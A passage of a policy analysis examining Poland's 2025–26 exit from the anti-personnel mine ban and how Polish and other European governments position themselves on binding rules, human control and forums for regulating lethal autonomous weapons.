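There is no public evidence that any Polish attack drone or ground robot picks its own targets. Limits on target selection would therefore restrict what Poland might want to build in the 2030s more than what its soldiers use today. The ministry has left itself free to build such weapons, since it plans for combat systems without direct human involvement and has postponed the question of who decides to strike. It has also promised to revise the strategy at least every three years, so the next revision is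 due by August 2027 and could add the rule on human approval that the current version lacks.

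## Poland's withdrawal from the landmine ban and the argument about one-sided limits

Poland left the international ban on anti-personnel mines ten days before the March 2026 Geneva session opened. Its government argued that obeying the ban gave an advantage to enemies that did not. No Polish official is on record as applying this argument to autonomous weapons, but it may well be behind the view in *Rzeczpospolita*.

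### How Poland left the Ottawa Convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off, but does not cover anti-tank mines. Poland ratified it only in December 2012. The government attributed the delay to defence needs, including a search for alternative weapons, in the reasons attached to its withdrawal bill, the Sejm's *Ustawa o wypowiedzeniu Konwencji o zakazie użycia, składowania, produkcji i przekazywania min* (2025). Poland destroyed 1,055,971 mines, finishing by April 2016, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland*.

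Poland's withdrawal from the landmine ban took less than a year. The government's national security committee recommended it on 11 March 2025, and a week later the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended that their countries leave. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025), they asked for "freedom of choice to potentially use new weapons systems". That wording is broad enough to cover autonomous drones, but the ministers were discussing only the mine treaty.

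Hardly anyone in parliament objected. The Sejm passed the bill on 25 June by 413 votes to 15, with three abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Poland, towards withdrawal from the anti-personnel mine treaty, criticism from Nobel laureates* (2025). Defence Minister Kosiniak-Kamysz said that Poland could not be "caged in a straitjacket". The Senate followed on 17 July by 84 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to Polskie Radio's *Senators vote to withdraw Poland from anti-landmine treaty* (2025). The president denounced the treaty on 5 August, Poland notified the UN on 20 August, and the exit took effect on 20 February 2026, according to *Oświadczenie rządowe z dnia 5 września 2025 r* (2025) in the official journal, Dziennik Ustaw. The Russian drones crossed the border three weeks after the notification, so they cannot have been the reason for it.

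The six-month wait comes from Article 20 of the treaty, which also says that a member at war at the end of that period stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave. Ukrainian member of parliament Roman Kostenko said in Ukrinform's *Zelensky signs decree on Ukraine's withdrawal from anti-personnel mine ban convention*, "We cannot remain constrained while the enemy operates without restrictions." In July 2025 Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports their reply that the treaty does not allow this. A country that expects an attack has to leave while it is at peace, and a cautious defence ministry might conclude that it is safer never to join.

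Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their exits in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026. Abramson calls the five departures the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland condemned Belarus along with Russia in its notice of withdrawal, but Ivanova (2026) pointed out in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall* that Belarus, Poland's neighbour, has stayed in the treaty.

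Poland intends to act on its withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention. The day before it took effect, Prime Minister Tusk said the army would be able to mine the border within two days (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). Deputy Defence Minister Paweł Zalewski had already announced that Poland would make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War and might export them to Ukraine. By July the ministry was consulting manufacturers, and the company Belma in Bydgoszcz hoped to produce millions, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Finland was planning production on the same scale.

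### The official reasons and the objections

Poland's notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), has eight points. In the fourth, Poland argued that staying in the treaty put it at a grave disadvantage because hostile states might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". In the other points, it praised the treaty as a vital instrument, announced its exit "with deep regret" and promised to keep obeying humanitarian law.

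The bill gives the military case in more detail. Russia never joined the ban, has large stocks of mines and uses them against Ukraine. Mines slow an advancing army, break it up and push it onto ground where it fights badly. They matter most at the start of a war, when the attacker has more troops. The government also expected little political damage, since four other countries were leaving at the same time.

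In autumn 2025, when Poland explained its vote on a UN resolution about the mine ban, it described itself as a frontline member of NATO and the EU that had to keep its defence credible. It also promised to develop "modern and controlled defensive means" and to take part in global efforts that balance humanitarian concerns with legitimate security needs. Poland is not known to have given a comparable explanation when it abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons that autumn.

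Poland has rejected a ban on anti-personnel mines but still accepts regulation of them through the CCW, the treaty under which the Geneva talks are held. In the bill, the government pointed out that a CCW protocol still applies, which sets technical requirements for these mines but does not ban them. It also promised to make or buy only mines that deactivate themselves or that soldiers can control remotely. The March draft calls for similar features in autonomous weapons, so Poland could support much of the rolling text.

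New Zealand objected to the withdrawals at the UN on 23 October 2025. In the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025), its delegate Kate de Boer accepted that these were sovereign decisions but said her government was "deeply concerned". She argued that states must reinforce such commitments as security worsens, and that humanitarian protections must not be set aside when people need them most. In the same speech, she called for multilateral limits on autonomous weapons. De Boer named Poland among five states leaving the mine ban and the cluster munitions treaty, but only Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, which Poland had never joined.

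The treaty's members responded more mildly, expressing "regret" in the final report of their December meeting, wording that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, found too weak, according to Abramson. In the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, the Dutch delegation also regretted the exits but acknowledged the circumstances in which the governments had felt compelled to leave.

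Some critics also reject the military case. Amnesty International's *Petycja w sprawie wypowiedzenia Konwencji Ottawskiej* (2025) argued that anti-personnel mines are obsolete and that the harm to civilians far exceeds their usefulness. Mines can move over the years, even if an army recorded where it laid them, and people fleeing a battle may have to cross them. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

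The Polish deputy Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska replied that Ukrainians had laid almost three million anti-personnel mines on the border at the start of the invasion, and that these had delayed the Russians considerably (UNN, *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). That number needs checking. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes growing signs of Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, on an unclear scale. It is also uncertain how much anti-personnel mines would add to the anti-tank mines that Poland was always free to lay. Her other argument, which doesn't depend on the number, was that any war would put mines on Polish soil, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

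### A treaty restrains those who obey it

The argument in the notice has three steps:

1. A treaty restrains only the states that obey it.
2. Russia is outside the treaty, or would break it.
3. The treaty therefore weakens the state that Russia is most likely to attack.

The first step is mostly true, but it applies to all humanitarian law, which restrains one side more than the other whenever a lawful army fights an unlawful one. Poland wrote in its notice that Russia and Belarus show blatant disregard for international law, and in the same document it promised to go on protecting civilians. If one-sidedness were enough to justify leaving a treaty, it would also justify leaving the Geneva Conventions, which no one in Warsaw proposes.

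The argument therefore also assumes that the weapon is worth more to the defender than the rule is to civilians. The Polish philosopher Maciej Zając (2024) argues that the law of armed conflict is already a compromise between military need and humanity, so an army cannot cite military need again as a reason to break it. In his view, a ban that goes beyond that law contains no such compromise, and governments may weigh it against the defence they would lose.

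By this test, Poland could complain only about the parts of the March draft that go beyond existing law, such as the limits on area, duration and targets. Poland says it will obey the rest whatever Russia does.

Treaties can also influence states that never join. The United States stayed outside the mine ban, yet by Abramson's account it used such mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and it stopped making new ones. However, an American directive of 2 December 2025 reversed much of this restraint, and there is no sign that the treaty ever influenced Russia.

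### Russia inside and outside the treaty

For mines, the second step of the argument rests on the fact that Russia has not signed the treaty. Zalewski made the same point on the day Poland left, according to Manila Bulletin's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026). Belarus is a party to the treaty, but this complicates the argument only slightly, because the Russian army could still attack from Belarusian territory.

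Autonomous weapons are different because Russia belongs to the CCW and can block any protocol there. This leaves three possibilities.

Russia might block the protocol, in which case the Geneva talks would produce no rule for Poland to obey while Russia ignored it. Other states could then write a treaty elsewhere, which would most resemble the mine ban. Poland could decline to join, but its allies' membership might still cause it problems. The Ottawa Convention forbids members to assist anyone in doing what it prohibits, and a similar clause could make it difficult for German troops, for example, to fight beside Polish units that used autonomous drones.

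Russia might also allow a protocol to be adopted but not join it. Under Article 7 of the CCW, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must still follow it towards one another. They must follow it towards an outsider only if the outsider agrees to apply it too. Unless a new protocol was written differently, Poland's limits on using autonomous weapons would therefore probably not apply in a war with Russia alone, although general humanitarian law still would. Members of the Ottawa Convention, by contrast, give up mines in all circumstances.

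Article 7 would be little help to a country that had promised never to build the weapon, because its army would have none to use. But the March draft restricts production only of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and Poland says it would not use those anyway.

The last possibility, that Russia joins and cheats, is the most serious for Poland. Inspectors can dig up a mine and identify it, but two drones with the same camera and computer may differ only in their software, which an army can replace without changing anything an inspector could see. Russia's testing of drones that pick their own targets suggests that it would be tempted to cheat. Poland would then fall behind Russia even though both had accepted the same limits. It also could not leave quickly, because under Article 9 of the CCW withdrawal takes a year, and a state at war when the year ends remains bound until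 the war is over.

That risk is a reason for Poland to keep enough research going to catch up, and to insist on a right to withdraw from any protocol. It's a weaker reason to oppose every protocol, since Russia can build the same drones if there is no protocol.

### Whether limits weaken the defender

The third step of the argument applies unusually well to mines. They stay where soldiers put them, so they are more useful to an army that wants to hold ground than to one that wants to cross it. Giving them up plausibly weakens Poland more than it would weaken an invader.

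Autonomous drones can be used to defend a border or to attack across it. If software replaces pilots, the number of drones a country can launch depends more on how many its factories can build. That would help Poland if it is short of soldiers, and help Russia if it can build more drones. It is unclear which effect is larger, and this may change as the weapons develop.

Very small autonomous weapons would probably help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Deadlock*, a survey of possible rules, Zając (2022) warned that an autonomous weapon the size of a penknife could favour surprise attacks on civilians and sensitive infrastructure. He was thinking partly of terrorists, but a state could also smuggle such weapons in before a war. Foreign Minister Sikorski told parliament that Poland has dealt with sabotage and arson, so it would be better off if nobody made these weapons.

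The war would also be fought over Polish towns. A rule that an autonomous drone may search only a defined area for a limited time would protect the people living there from mistakes by Polish software, whether or not Russia follows it. The danger from one's own side is real, since a defender's stray missile did the worst damage to a building in September 2025. Poland could write such a rule into its own regulations without a treaty. A treaty might also restrain Russian drones, but only to the extent that Russia complied.

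Another difference favours caution about new bans. Poland had to leave the mine ban publicly, apologise for leaving, and rebuild an industry after destroying a million mines. Staying out of a ban on autonomous weapons would be easier, because Poland has promised nothing yet. But for the same reason, Poland loses nothing today by helping to write the rules, and doing so would give it more influence over the exceptions.

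The UN votes suggest that a state can object to one-sided limits on landmines and still support work on autonomous weapons. By November 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all notified the UN that they were leaving the mine ban. All except Poland still voted in committee for that year's non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons.

### What Polish scholars and campaigners want

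Among Polish scholars, Zając comes closest to the view reported by *Rzeczpospolita*, though he wants more rules than that comparison suggests. In the 2024 article, he divides the burden of proof. Those who want to use an autonomous weapon must show, through realistic tests of the particular model, that it can comply with the law. He suspects that many designs, perhaps all of them for a time, would fail. His example of a lawful use is an unmanned fighter in airspace closed to civilian traffic, where every aircraft is military and the crews have no practical way to surrender.

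Zając argues that those who want a ban for other reasons carry the burden of proof. A government has a duty to protect its citizens, so anyone who asks it to give up a potentially decisive weapon must offer a reason as weighty as national defence. His main examples of threatened countries are Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea, but the same reasoning applies to Poland. He finds appeals to human dignity too vague to meet this standard. He takes the danger to nuclear stability more seriously but thinks narrower rules could deal with it. He also argues that another treaty would do little to change the behaviour of terrorists and authoritarian regimes that already reject the law.

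The argument depends heavily on Zając's explicit assumption that autonomous weapons will bring a large military advantage. He defends it partly by saying that the debate would hardly matter otherwise. Evidence from Ukraine supports the assumption for drones that follow a target chosen by a person, but barely supports it for drones that choose their own targets. If the advantage turns out to be modest, a government gives up less by accepting limits, so a weaker case would be enough to justify them.

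His 2022 article contains the rules he would accept. He proposes to ban nuclear-armed autonomous weapons and any possession of autonomous weapons by non-state groups. He also wants renewable moratoria, each lasting several years, on:

- autonomous attacks on people, as opposed to tanks, ships and aircraft;
- weapons below a certain size;
- machines that change their own behaviour by learning in combat;
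- automation of command above the lowest tactical level.

Moratoria partly answer the worry that a treaty would outlast the technology it was written for, because states could let a moratorium lapse once weapons passed the tests. The first moratorium on the list would cover weapons that target people but not those that target equipment, roughly as the Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-tank mines. Zając thinks armies would lose little, since most of the military advantage comes from attacking equipment. Poland has just left the Ottawa Convention because it decided that the same limit on mines weakened its defence too much, so it might not accept one on drones.

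He also considers two stricter options in case autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law. One is a regional ban, modelled on the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Africa. He sees Latin America as promising because 13 of its 20 states had endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons, compared with four states in Europe. He concedes that a regional ban does little against an aggressor from outside the region. That limitation is decisive for Poland, because a European ban without Russia would reproduce the asymmetry Poland complained of.

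The other option, a pledge of no first use, fits Poland's problem much better. Poland would build autonomous weapons and promise to use them only if an enemy did so first. It would pay for weapons it hoped never to use, but it would not be defenceless if Russia cheated. However, it would be hard to tell who had used them first. A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt, whereas in Zaporizhzhia investigators had to examine wreckage and code before they could say that nobody had been steering the drone. A government under attack might accuse the enemy of first use on thin evidence, or spend weeks looking for proof.

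Joanna Kulesza also reasons from Poland's location but views international rules more favourably. Writing for the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, in October 2025, she argued that the war in neighbouring Ukraine makes autonomous weapons a practical security problem for Poland. She warned that, without regulation, these weapons could increase the risk of unintended clashes in the region and complicate Poland's obligations to NATO and the EU. The argument about one-sided limits leaves out this danger because it covers only a war that Russia has chosen to start. A drone that responds wrongly to a border incident might start a war that neither government wanted, though Kulesza gives no example of this.

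She recommended that Poland review its existing and planned systems, set national standards and take an active part in writing the rules at the UN. She was responding to the Potsdam Call, an August 2025 appeal in which scientists, diplomats and lawyers asked for meaningful human control but not a total ban. Four weeks after her article appeared, Poland abstained in the First Committee.

The Civil Affairs Institute, the Polish member of Stop Killer Robots, asks for a treaty. According to the University of Wrocław's *Are you aware?*, the coalition wants to ban lethal AI-based weapons beyond human control, and the institute tries to get Polish diplomats more involved in the international talks. Kaja Kowalczewska, who wrote the first Polish monograph devoted entirely to AI in war, advises the institute, but this does not necessarily mean she supports its demand for a ban.

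The institute's aim could still allow Poland the weapons its defence ministry wants, depending on what "beyond human control" means. If it means that nobody can limit or stop the weapon, a drone confined to a stretch of front for half an hour could remain lawful, and the institute and the army could agree. If it means that a person has not approved every strike, Poland would have to give up the combat systems "without direct human involvement" that the ministry plans for 2039, and the argument about Russian cheating would arise again.

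## How other European governments differ

Several European governments, led by Austria, already want the treaty that Polish campaigners are asking their government to support. France, Germany and Italy also want rules but care less about their legal form. The United Kingdom avoids the question of a treaty, and Türkiye rejects one.

The best evidence of other European governments' positions comes from a meeting to prepare the November Review Conference, held the week after the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At the meeting, 26 governments gave their views on what should happen next. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows nine European speakers besides Russia: Austria, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Norway, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Poland, Ukraine, the Baltic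 states, Finland, Romania and the European Union did not speak, although any of them may have done so in the general debate the day before.

### Who wants a binding treaty

The delegates were discussing the mandate for the next round of talks. They would draft an instrument for states to adopt under a negotiating mandate, or keep discussing what one might contain under another deliberative mandate.

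Austria asked for a negotiating mandate and then a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Its delegate said that many different national interpretations could otherwise undermine the law, which is a practical reply to governments that consider existing law sufficient. Austria was already convinced in *LAWS informal consultations* (2025), its statement for the talks in New York, that only a legally binding instrument could address the concerns about these weapons. That autumn it called a legal framework with "clear red lines" a priority.

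Ireland also wanted a protocol and ruled out further conceptual discussions. Switzerland and Norway left more room for compromise. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a combination of legal duties and political commitments. Norway thought a binding instrument should be one aim of the negotiations, alongside practical guidelines. Some governments wanted experts to work out more of the details first, but Norway argued that this could happen during negotiations. It pointed out that when CCW members negotiated rules on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s, their mandate also provided for expert meetings.

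France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that it was ready to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument" without mentioning negotiations or whether it should be binding. Both had gone further when they joined the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Stop Killer Robots (2025) described as a call to begin negotiating from the rolling text.

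The softer language of September 2026 does not necessarily mean that France and Germany had changed their minds. Any one state could block a negotiating mandate, so a government that insisted on one risked ending the talks. France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore had just circulated a paper of options for the next step. According to Brazil, one option was to continue the existing mandate. Brazil and Ireland both refused to consider that option.

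Italy wanted the Review Conference to make progress "towards effective multilateral governance", which could mean a treaty or a code of conduct. Spain asked only for the best possible mandate within the CCW. The British delegate wanted a new mandate with broad support and did not mention a treaty or protocol on autonomous weapons. This is consistent with Britain's sponsorship of the 2023 draft articles, which set out existing law.

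Türkiye was much blunter. On the last day of the Group's talks, its delegate said its "consistent position" was that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one, according to a United Nations transcript. A few days later, Russia also said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Poland has never said anything like this in public, so its abstentions alone do not show that it shares Türkiye's position.

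### What to ban

The governments are much closer on what to ban, because most accept the two-tier approach. Spain said this approach had been a priority for it from the beginning. Norway wants the next mandate to allow for prohibitions, regulations and guidelines together. At the same meeting, the ICRC asked states to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones. None of the nine European governments called for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

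France has a more detailed doctrine than most. Pribetich (2026), a member of the French National Assembly's European affairs committee, explained it to the committee in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*. France rejects weapons that can change the framework for their own use or attack without human validation. It allows weapons with autonomous functions if commanders define the circumstances of use in advance and a person makes the final decision to attack.

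Pribetich thought this distinction too formal. He argued that a legal threshold gives armies a reason to build weapons that stay just below it and to raise their autonomy quickly when a war starts. He compared this, with reservations, to countries that stay just short of having a nuclear weapon. His objection is close to the Polish worry about cheating, since a software change could turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one. But it applies to both sides, because under the French rule Poland could keep the same capability in reserve as Russia.

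The committee added a sentence to its resolution clarifying that the definition of LAWS excludes weapons under human control. Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Emmanuel Macron's party, had proposed it because the original wording might have covered missile defences and targeting aids already in service. Pribetich agreed and gave the guided missile as an example of what should stay lawful. Poland has ordered SAN, a system for shooting down large numbers of drones, so it would have good reason to support the same exception.

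### Italy's comments, paragraph by paragraph

Italy's statements from the March session illustrate its support for the two-tier approach. In *Section II* (2026), its statement on humanitarian law, Italy referred to "the future instrument" as if states were certain to write one. It had no comments on the first four paragraphs. The chair had replaced the passage on human control with a clause under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience apply even where no specific rule does. Italy accepted the change, although it strongly supports the concept of human control.

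Italy was more critical of the limits themselves. In *Section III* (2026), Italy asked the chair to bring paragraph 4 closer to Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the existing rule on indiscriminate attacks. It also wanted the paragraph to acknowledge that users cannot always anticipate every effect of a weapon, particularly unforeseeable effects with an outside cause.

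Italy's wording could matter a great deal to an army that expects jamming. Suppose an enemy jammer sends a Polish drone off course and it hits a village. Under a strict duty to anticipate effects, the commander should not have launched a drone that could go astray like this. Under Italy's wording, the commander could argue that the jamming was an outside cause. That argument would probably fail in a war where both sides jam constantly, because the risk would be foreseeable. It would be much stronger if the enemy used a technique nobody had seen before.

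Italy also found the wording on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and use in training unclear, and feared that it could hold back research. It suggested deleting paragraph 5, arguing that other passages already covered its content, but was willing to consider alternative language. Poland's defence ministry wants to develop autonomous combat systems by 2039, so it would also have reason to object to wording that could hold back research.

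Italy wanted to keep the chair's text on human involvement. It described the paragraph on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as of the utmost importance. It supported the duty to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, the measures for doing so, and the rule that a person must intervene before a weapon's mission parameters change significantly. Italy pointed out that this rule would limit systems that keep learning after activation and alter the parameters people have set for them. It was also willing to restore a reference to ethics if other delegations wanted it.

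Italy resisted restrictions on which weapons a state may build but accepted restrictions on how soldiers may use them. It raised these objections without opposing an instrument, and a Polish delegation with similar worries about research could have done the same.

### How much human control

Nearly everyone agrees that people must have some control over a weapon, but they have very different arrangements in mind. In his 2025 briefing, published by Netherlands and You, In den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has exercised human control. He thought probably not, but admitted it was hard to say where the line should be.

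French deputies argued over the same problem in June 2026. Pribetich's draft resolution demanded "effective" human control over any decision to use lethal force. Le Grip wanted "appropriate" control, which she described as the position France had defended in Geneva for years. Under that approach, how much control is needed depends on the weapon, the mission and the circumstances. Control includes work done before launch, such as checking data, testing the system and limiting the area and time in which it operates. People can allow the weapon more autonomy after launch if they have exercised more control beforehand.

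Pribetich considers control effective only if a person understands the system well enough, can notice its mistakes, has the time and means to intervene, and has the power to stop it. The committee sided with him and kept the word "effective".

These definitions would give different results for the weapon Poland may want most, a drone that keeps hunting armoured vehicles after jamming cuts its radio link. An army could claim appropriate control if it had tested the drone and confined it to a stretch of front for half an hour, but it could hardly claim effective control in Pribetich's sense, because nobody could stop the drone once the link was lost. The committee's resolution is therefore stricter than the French position as Le Grip described it.

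Other governments disagree along similar lines. Austria told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Norway wanted a person to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. In March, Belgium argued in the United Nations session that military commanders themselves demand weapons with predictable and controllable effects. Türkiye said control does not have to be constant and direct at every phase of use. Its position on this point is close to France's, though the two countries disagree about a treaty. Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

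### Geneva or somewhere else

Most of the European governments at the September meeting wanted to continue the talks in the CCW. Germany called it the right place, and the United Kingdom considered it uniquely suited to the subject. Russia also wanted to keep the talks there and said that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. These governments may have very different reasons, since Austria wants the CCW to produce a protocol and Russia can use the CCW's consensus rule to prevent one.

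In den Bosch, who gave the main argument for staying, would rather spend extra time on a consensus "with everybody on board" than settle for a quick fix with limited support among the militarily significant states. He also thought that many, if not all, states were deeply interested in some of the capabilities LAWS could provide. A treaty without those states would not limit the most advanced arsenals.

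He was speaking as chair, however, so his views may not be those of the Dutch government. When he presented the final report in September, he promised to support the next stage "in my national capacity" but did not say what the Netherlands wanted. No Dutch national statement from 2026 on a binding treaty has been found. Like every other EU member except Poland, the Netherlands supported the 2025 resolution in committee.

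Austria treats the New York consultations as an addition to the Geneva talks. Kmentt (2026), in *Remarks by Ambassador Kmentt at the ASEAN Regional Forum Inter-Sessional Meeting*, said that the consultations mandated in 2024 had allowed the Geneva chair to hear more diverse views. The chair, In den Bosch, had made a similar point in 2025, noting that talks elsewhere could cover topics for which his Group had neither the mandate nor the time. Austria and Belgium both have limited patience with the Geneva talks. At the March session, the Belgian delegate said he respected the wish to stay in the CCW but warned that the CCW risked becoming "a debating club".

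French deputies were more openly divided. Pribetich considered the CCW the proper forum but argued that 13 years of talks had shown unanimity to be unattainable, so willing states should move ahead. Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, said the French government was hypocritical to insist on the CCW when it knew Russia would block progress there. Le Grip replied that a treaty binds only the states that sign it, and that a conference without the main developers of these weapons would scatter diplomatic effort for little result. The committee kept the resolution's call for a conference of like-minded states.

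Germany and Italy share the general preference for keeping the subject in the CCW in Geneva, but they voted in favour in 2025. This weakens the case that Poland abstained to keep it there.

### The European Union's common line

The committee adopted the resolution on 17 June 2026 under a title that mentions both a binding treaty and a common European position, but only the treaty remains in the text. Deputies deleted a paragraph urging the EU's institutions to take up the matter and another asking the French government to put it on their agenda. Pribetich had proposed a compromise asking the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, to draw up a common position. It lapsed when the committee deleted the paragraph it was meant to replace. He then changed another appeal, originally addressed to the CCW's European members, so that it addressed all its members.

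Le Grip argued that a common position would exceed the powers that the EU treaties give the Council, and that a binding instrument needed all the states concerned. Saintoul answered, more persuasively, that the Council already adopts common positions on armaments, for example on embargoes. Another paragraph invited the EU's institutions to write a doctrine on autonomy in weapons. Le Grip's objection is more convincing there, because each country decides how its own army fights. Pribetich replaced that paragraph with a request that France publicly clarify its own position. Jordan Guitton, of the far-right National Rally, wanted French diplomats to lead the talks and regarded a single European position as a threat to national interests.

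The resolution calls on states to negotiate from the rolling text of 12 May 2025, which it describes as a basis for consensus among the CCW's members. That description was optimistic, since the United States had said in March that even the later December version did not reflect a provisional consensus. The May text was also out of date, because In den Bosch had issued another version twelve days before the vote.

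Pribetich names Belgium, Austria, Germany, Spain and France as supporters of a binding instrument and thinks a more organised European initiative could build on their agreement. None of the five borders Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. Neither his report nor the debate mentions Poland or the EU's other eastern members. The EU normally decides foreign policy unanimously, so a common position would also need these governments' consent.

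He acknowledged that every state may fear that strict rules would favour less constrained rivals, and wrote that this partly explains the deadlock in Geneva. But he argued that a treaty can influence industry, military doctrine and diplomacy even in states that never join. The landmine ban offers some support for this in the case of the United States, but none for Russia.

The Socialist deputy Anna Pic asked Pribetich how to persuade people who see a treaty as a threat to military sovereignty. He welcomed her remarks but did not answer. Laurent Mazaury, a centrist, said that there was little point in existing if Europeans did not defend their beliefs. That argument is unlikely to reassure a defence ministry. Saintoul wanted an open debate on whether AI weapons would guarantee victory to states that refuse limits. He also thought that states willing to negotiate should show that giving up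 the weapons would not endanger them. Polish officials could reasonably ask for the same proof, but nobody in the debate provided it.

The EU's joint statements avoid these disagreements by staying general. On 11 August 2026 the EU spoke for all its members, including Poland, at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. Its *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026) favoured strengthening existing instruments "rather than duplicating" them. Austria could take this as support for a new protocol to the CCW, while a government that wants no treaty could take it as a reason to leave the CCW as it is. The statement was about new weapons technology in general, so it may not have been written with autonomous weapons in mind at all.

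According to Pribetich, the EU has also committed to human control over the critical functions of weapons, by which he means selecting targets and using lethal force. As the French debate shows, that wording can cover everything from a limit set before launch to a person who can stop the attack, so 27 governments can easily agree to it.

The European Parliament can adopt positions without those governments' agreement and has asked for much more. In September 2018 it called on the member states and the Council to work towards a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In January 2021 it again asked for a clear international framework and insisted on human responsibility. Its foreign policy resolutions do not bind governments, so Poland could abstain in New York despite both.

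### Poland's neighbours and Ukraine

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Romania, the countries whose situations most resemble Poland's, have said the least. There are no known statements from these governments in 2026 on a treaty, bans, human control or the right forum. Their votes for the 2025 resolution show that they were willing to encourage the Geneva talks, but not that they want a treaty, particularly as Latvia, Lithuania and Romania had reservations about a paragraph that Poland supported.

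All of them except Romania have also left the landmine ban. Poland is the only one of the six countries that left the ban without supporting the 2025 resolution.

Ukraine's position is even harder to establish. It abstained in 2024, has no recorded committee vote from 2025 and did not speak at the September 2026 meeting. Its conduct is also inconclusive, because its defence ministry requires a person to verify targets while its armed forces test drones that select targets on their own.

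Ukraine also has a legal reason to be careful about joining a new CCW protocol. The war has prevented it from leaving the landmine ban, and the CCW's withdrawal rules could keep it bound to a new protocol in the same way. No Ukrainian official is known to have made this connection to autonomous weapons.

The Belgian delegate reminded the March session that AI-driven autonomous systems were already attacking people, and Ireland noted in September that armies were using such systems more and more. Both governments cited this as a reason to write rules quickly, though a Ukrainian or Polish general might see it as a reason to ask for more of these weapons.

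### Does distance from Russia explain the pattern?

Being close to Russia may explain which EU governments had doubts about the 2024 resolution, but it can't explain why only Poland still had them a year later. Five of the eight EU members that border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine abstained in 2024, and none of the other 19 did. In the committee vote a year later, Poland was the only one of the eight that still abstained.

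The position of several other countries is also the opposite of what their location would suggest:

- Norway borders Russia and wants a negotiating mandate. With Ireland, it helped Brazil coordinate a statement by 47 states in September 2026 that called for negotiations.
- Finland has the EU's longest border with Russia and supported the resolution in both years.
- Moldova lies between Romania and Ukraine, yet it co-sponsored Austria's 2025 draft.
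- The United Kingdom is far from Russia but did not ask for a treaty.
- Türkiye has no land border with Russia and opposes a treaty more firmly than any NATO member on the Russian border has done in public.

Türkiye's reasons seem to be at least partly industrial. It is a major exporter of drones, and its delegate insisted that nothing in the Group's report should limit legitimate research, development and industry, or require states to share source code or training data.

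NATO membership is a better predictor than distance of which countries campaign for rules. Austria introduced the 2025 draft on behalf of itself and seven other European states: Belgium, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Moldova, San Marino and Switzerland. Of the eight, only Belgium is in NATO. Most of the others have small armed forces, or none, and would give up little by accepting limits. But nearly all of Poland's NATO allies in the EU voted for the draft without sponsoring it, so NATO membership does not explain Poland's abstention either.

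The table compares the positions that governments have expressed themselves, mostly in 2025 and 2026. A dash means that no such statement is known.

| State | Binding instrument | What to ban | Human control | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes, a protocol | Weapons beyond "clear red lines" | Humans always in control | CCW, with talks in New York as an addition |
| France | Open to negotiating an instrument | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | "Appropriate" to the case, according to Le Grip | CCW |
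| Germany | "A meaningful instrument", form open | Two tiers, as in the rolling text | – | CCW |
| Italy | "The future instrument", form open | Two tiers, with fewer limits on production | "Context-appropriate" | CCW |
| Norway | Yes, as one aim of negotiations | Two tiers, plus guidelines | A person authorises major changes to the mission | CCW |
| Netherlands | – | – | – | – (its ambassador, as chair, favoured the CCW) |
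| United Kingdom | Not mentioned in September 2026 | What existing law prohibits (2023) | – | CCW |
| Türkiye | No | – | Not constant or direct at every phase | CCW |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Romania | – | – | – | – |
| Ukraine | – | – | A person verifies targets (domestic rule) | – |
| Poland | – (abstained in 2024 and 2025) | – | "States must maintain control" (2025) | – (its president proposed the Security Council for AI rules) |

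## The text agreed in September 2026 and the November decision

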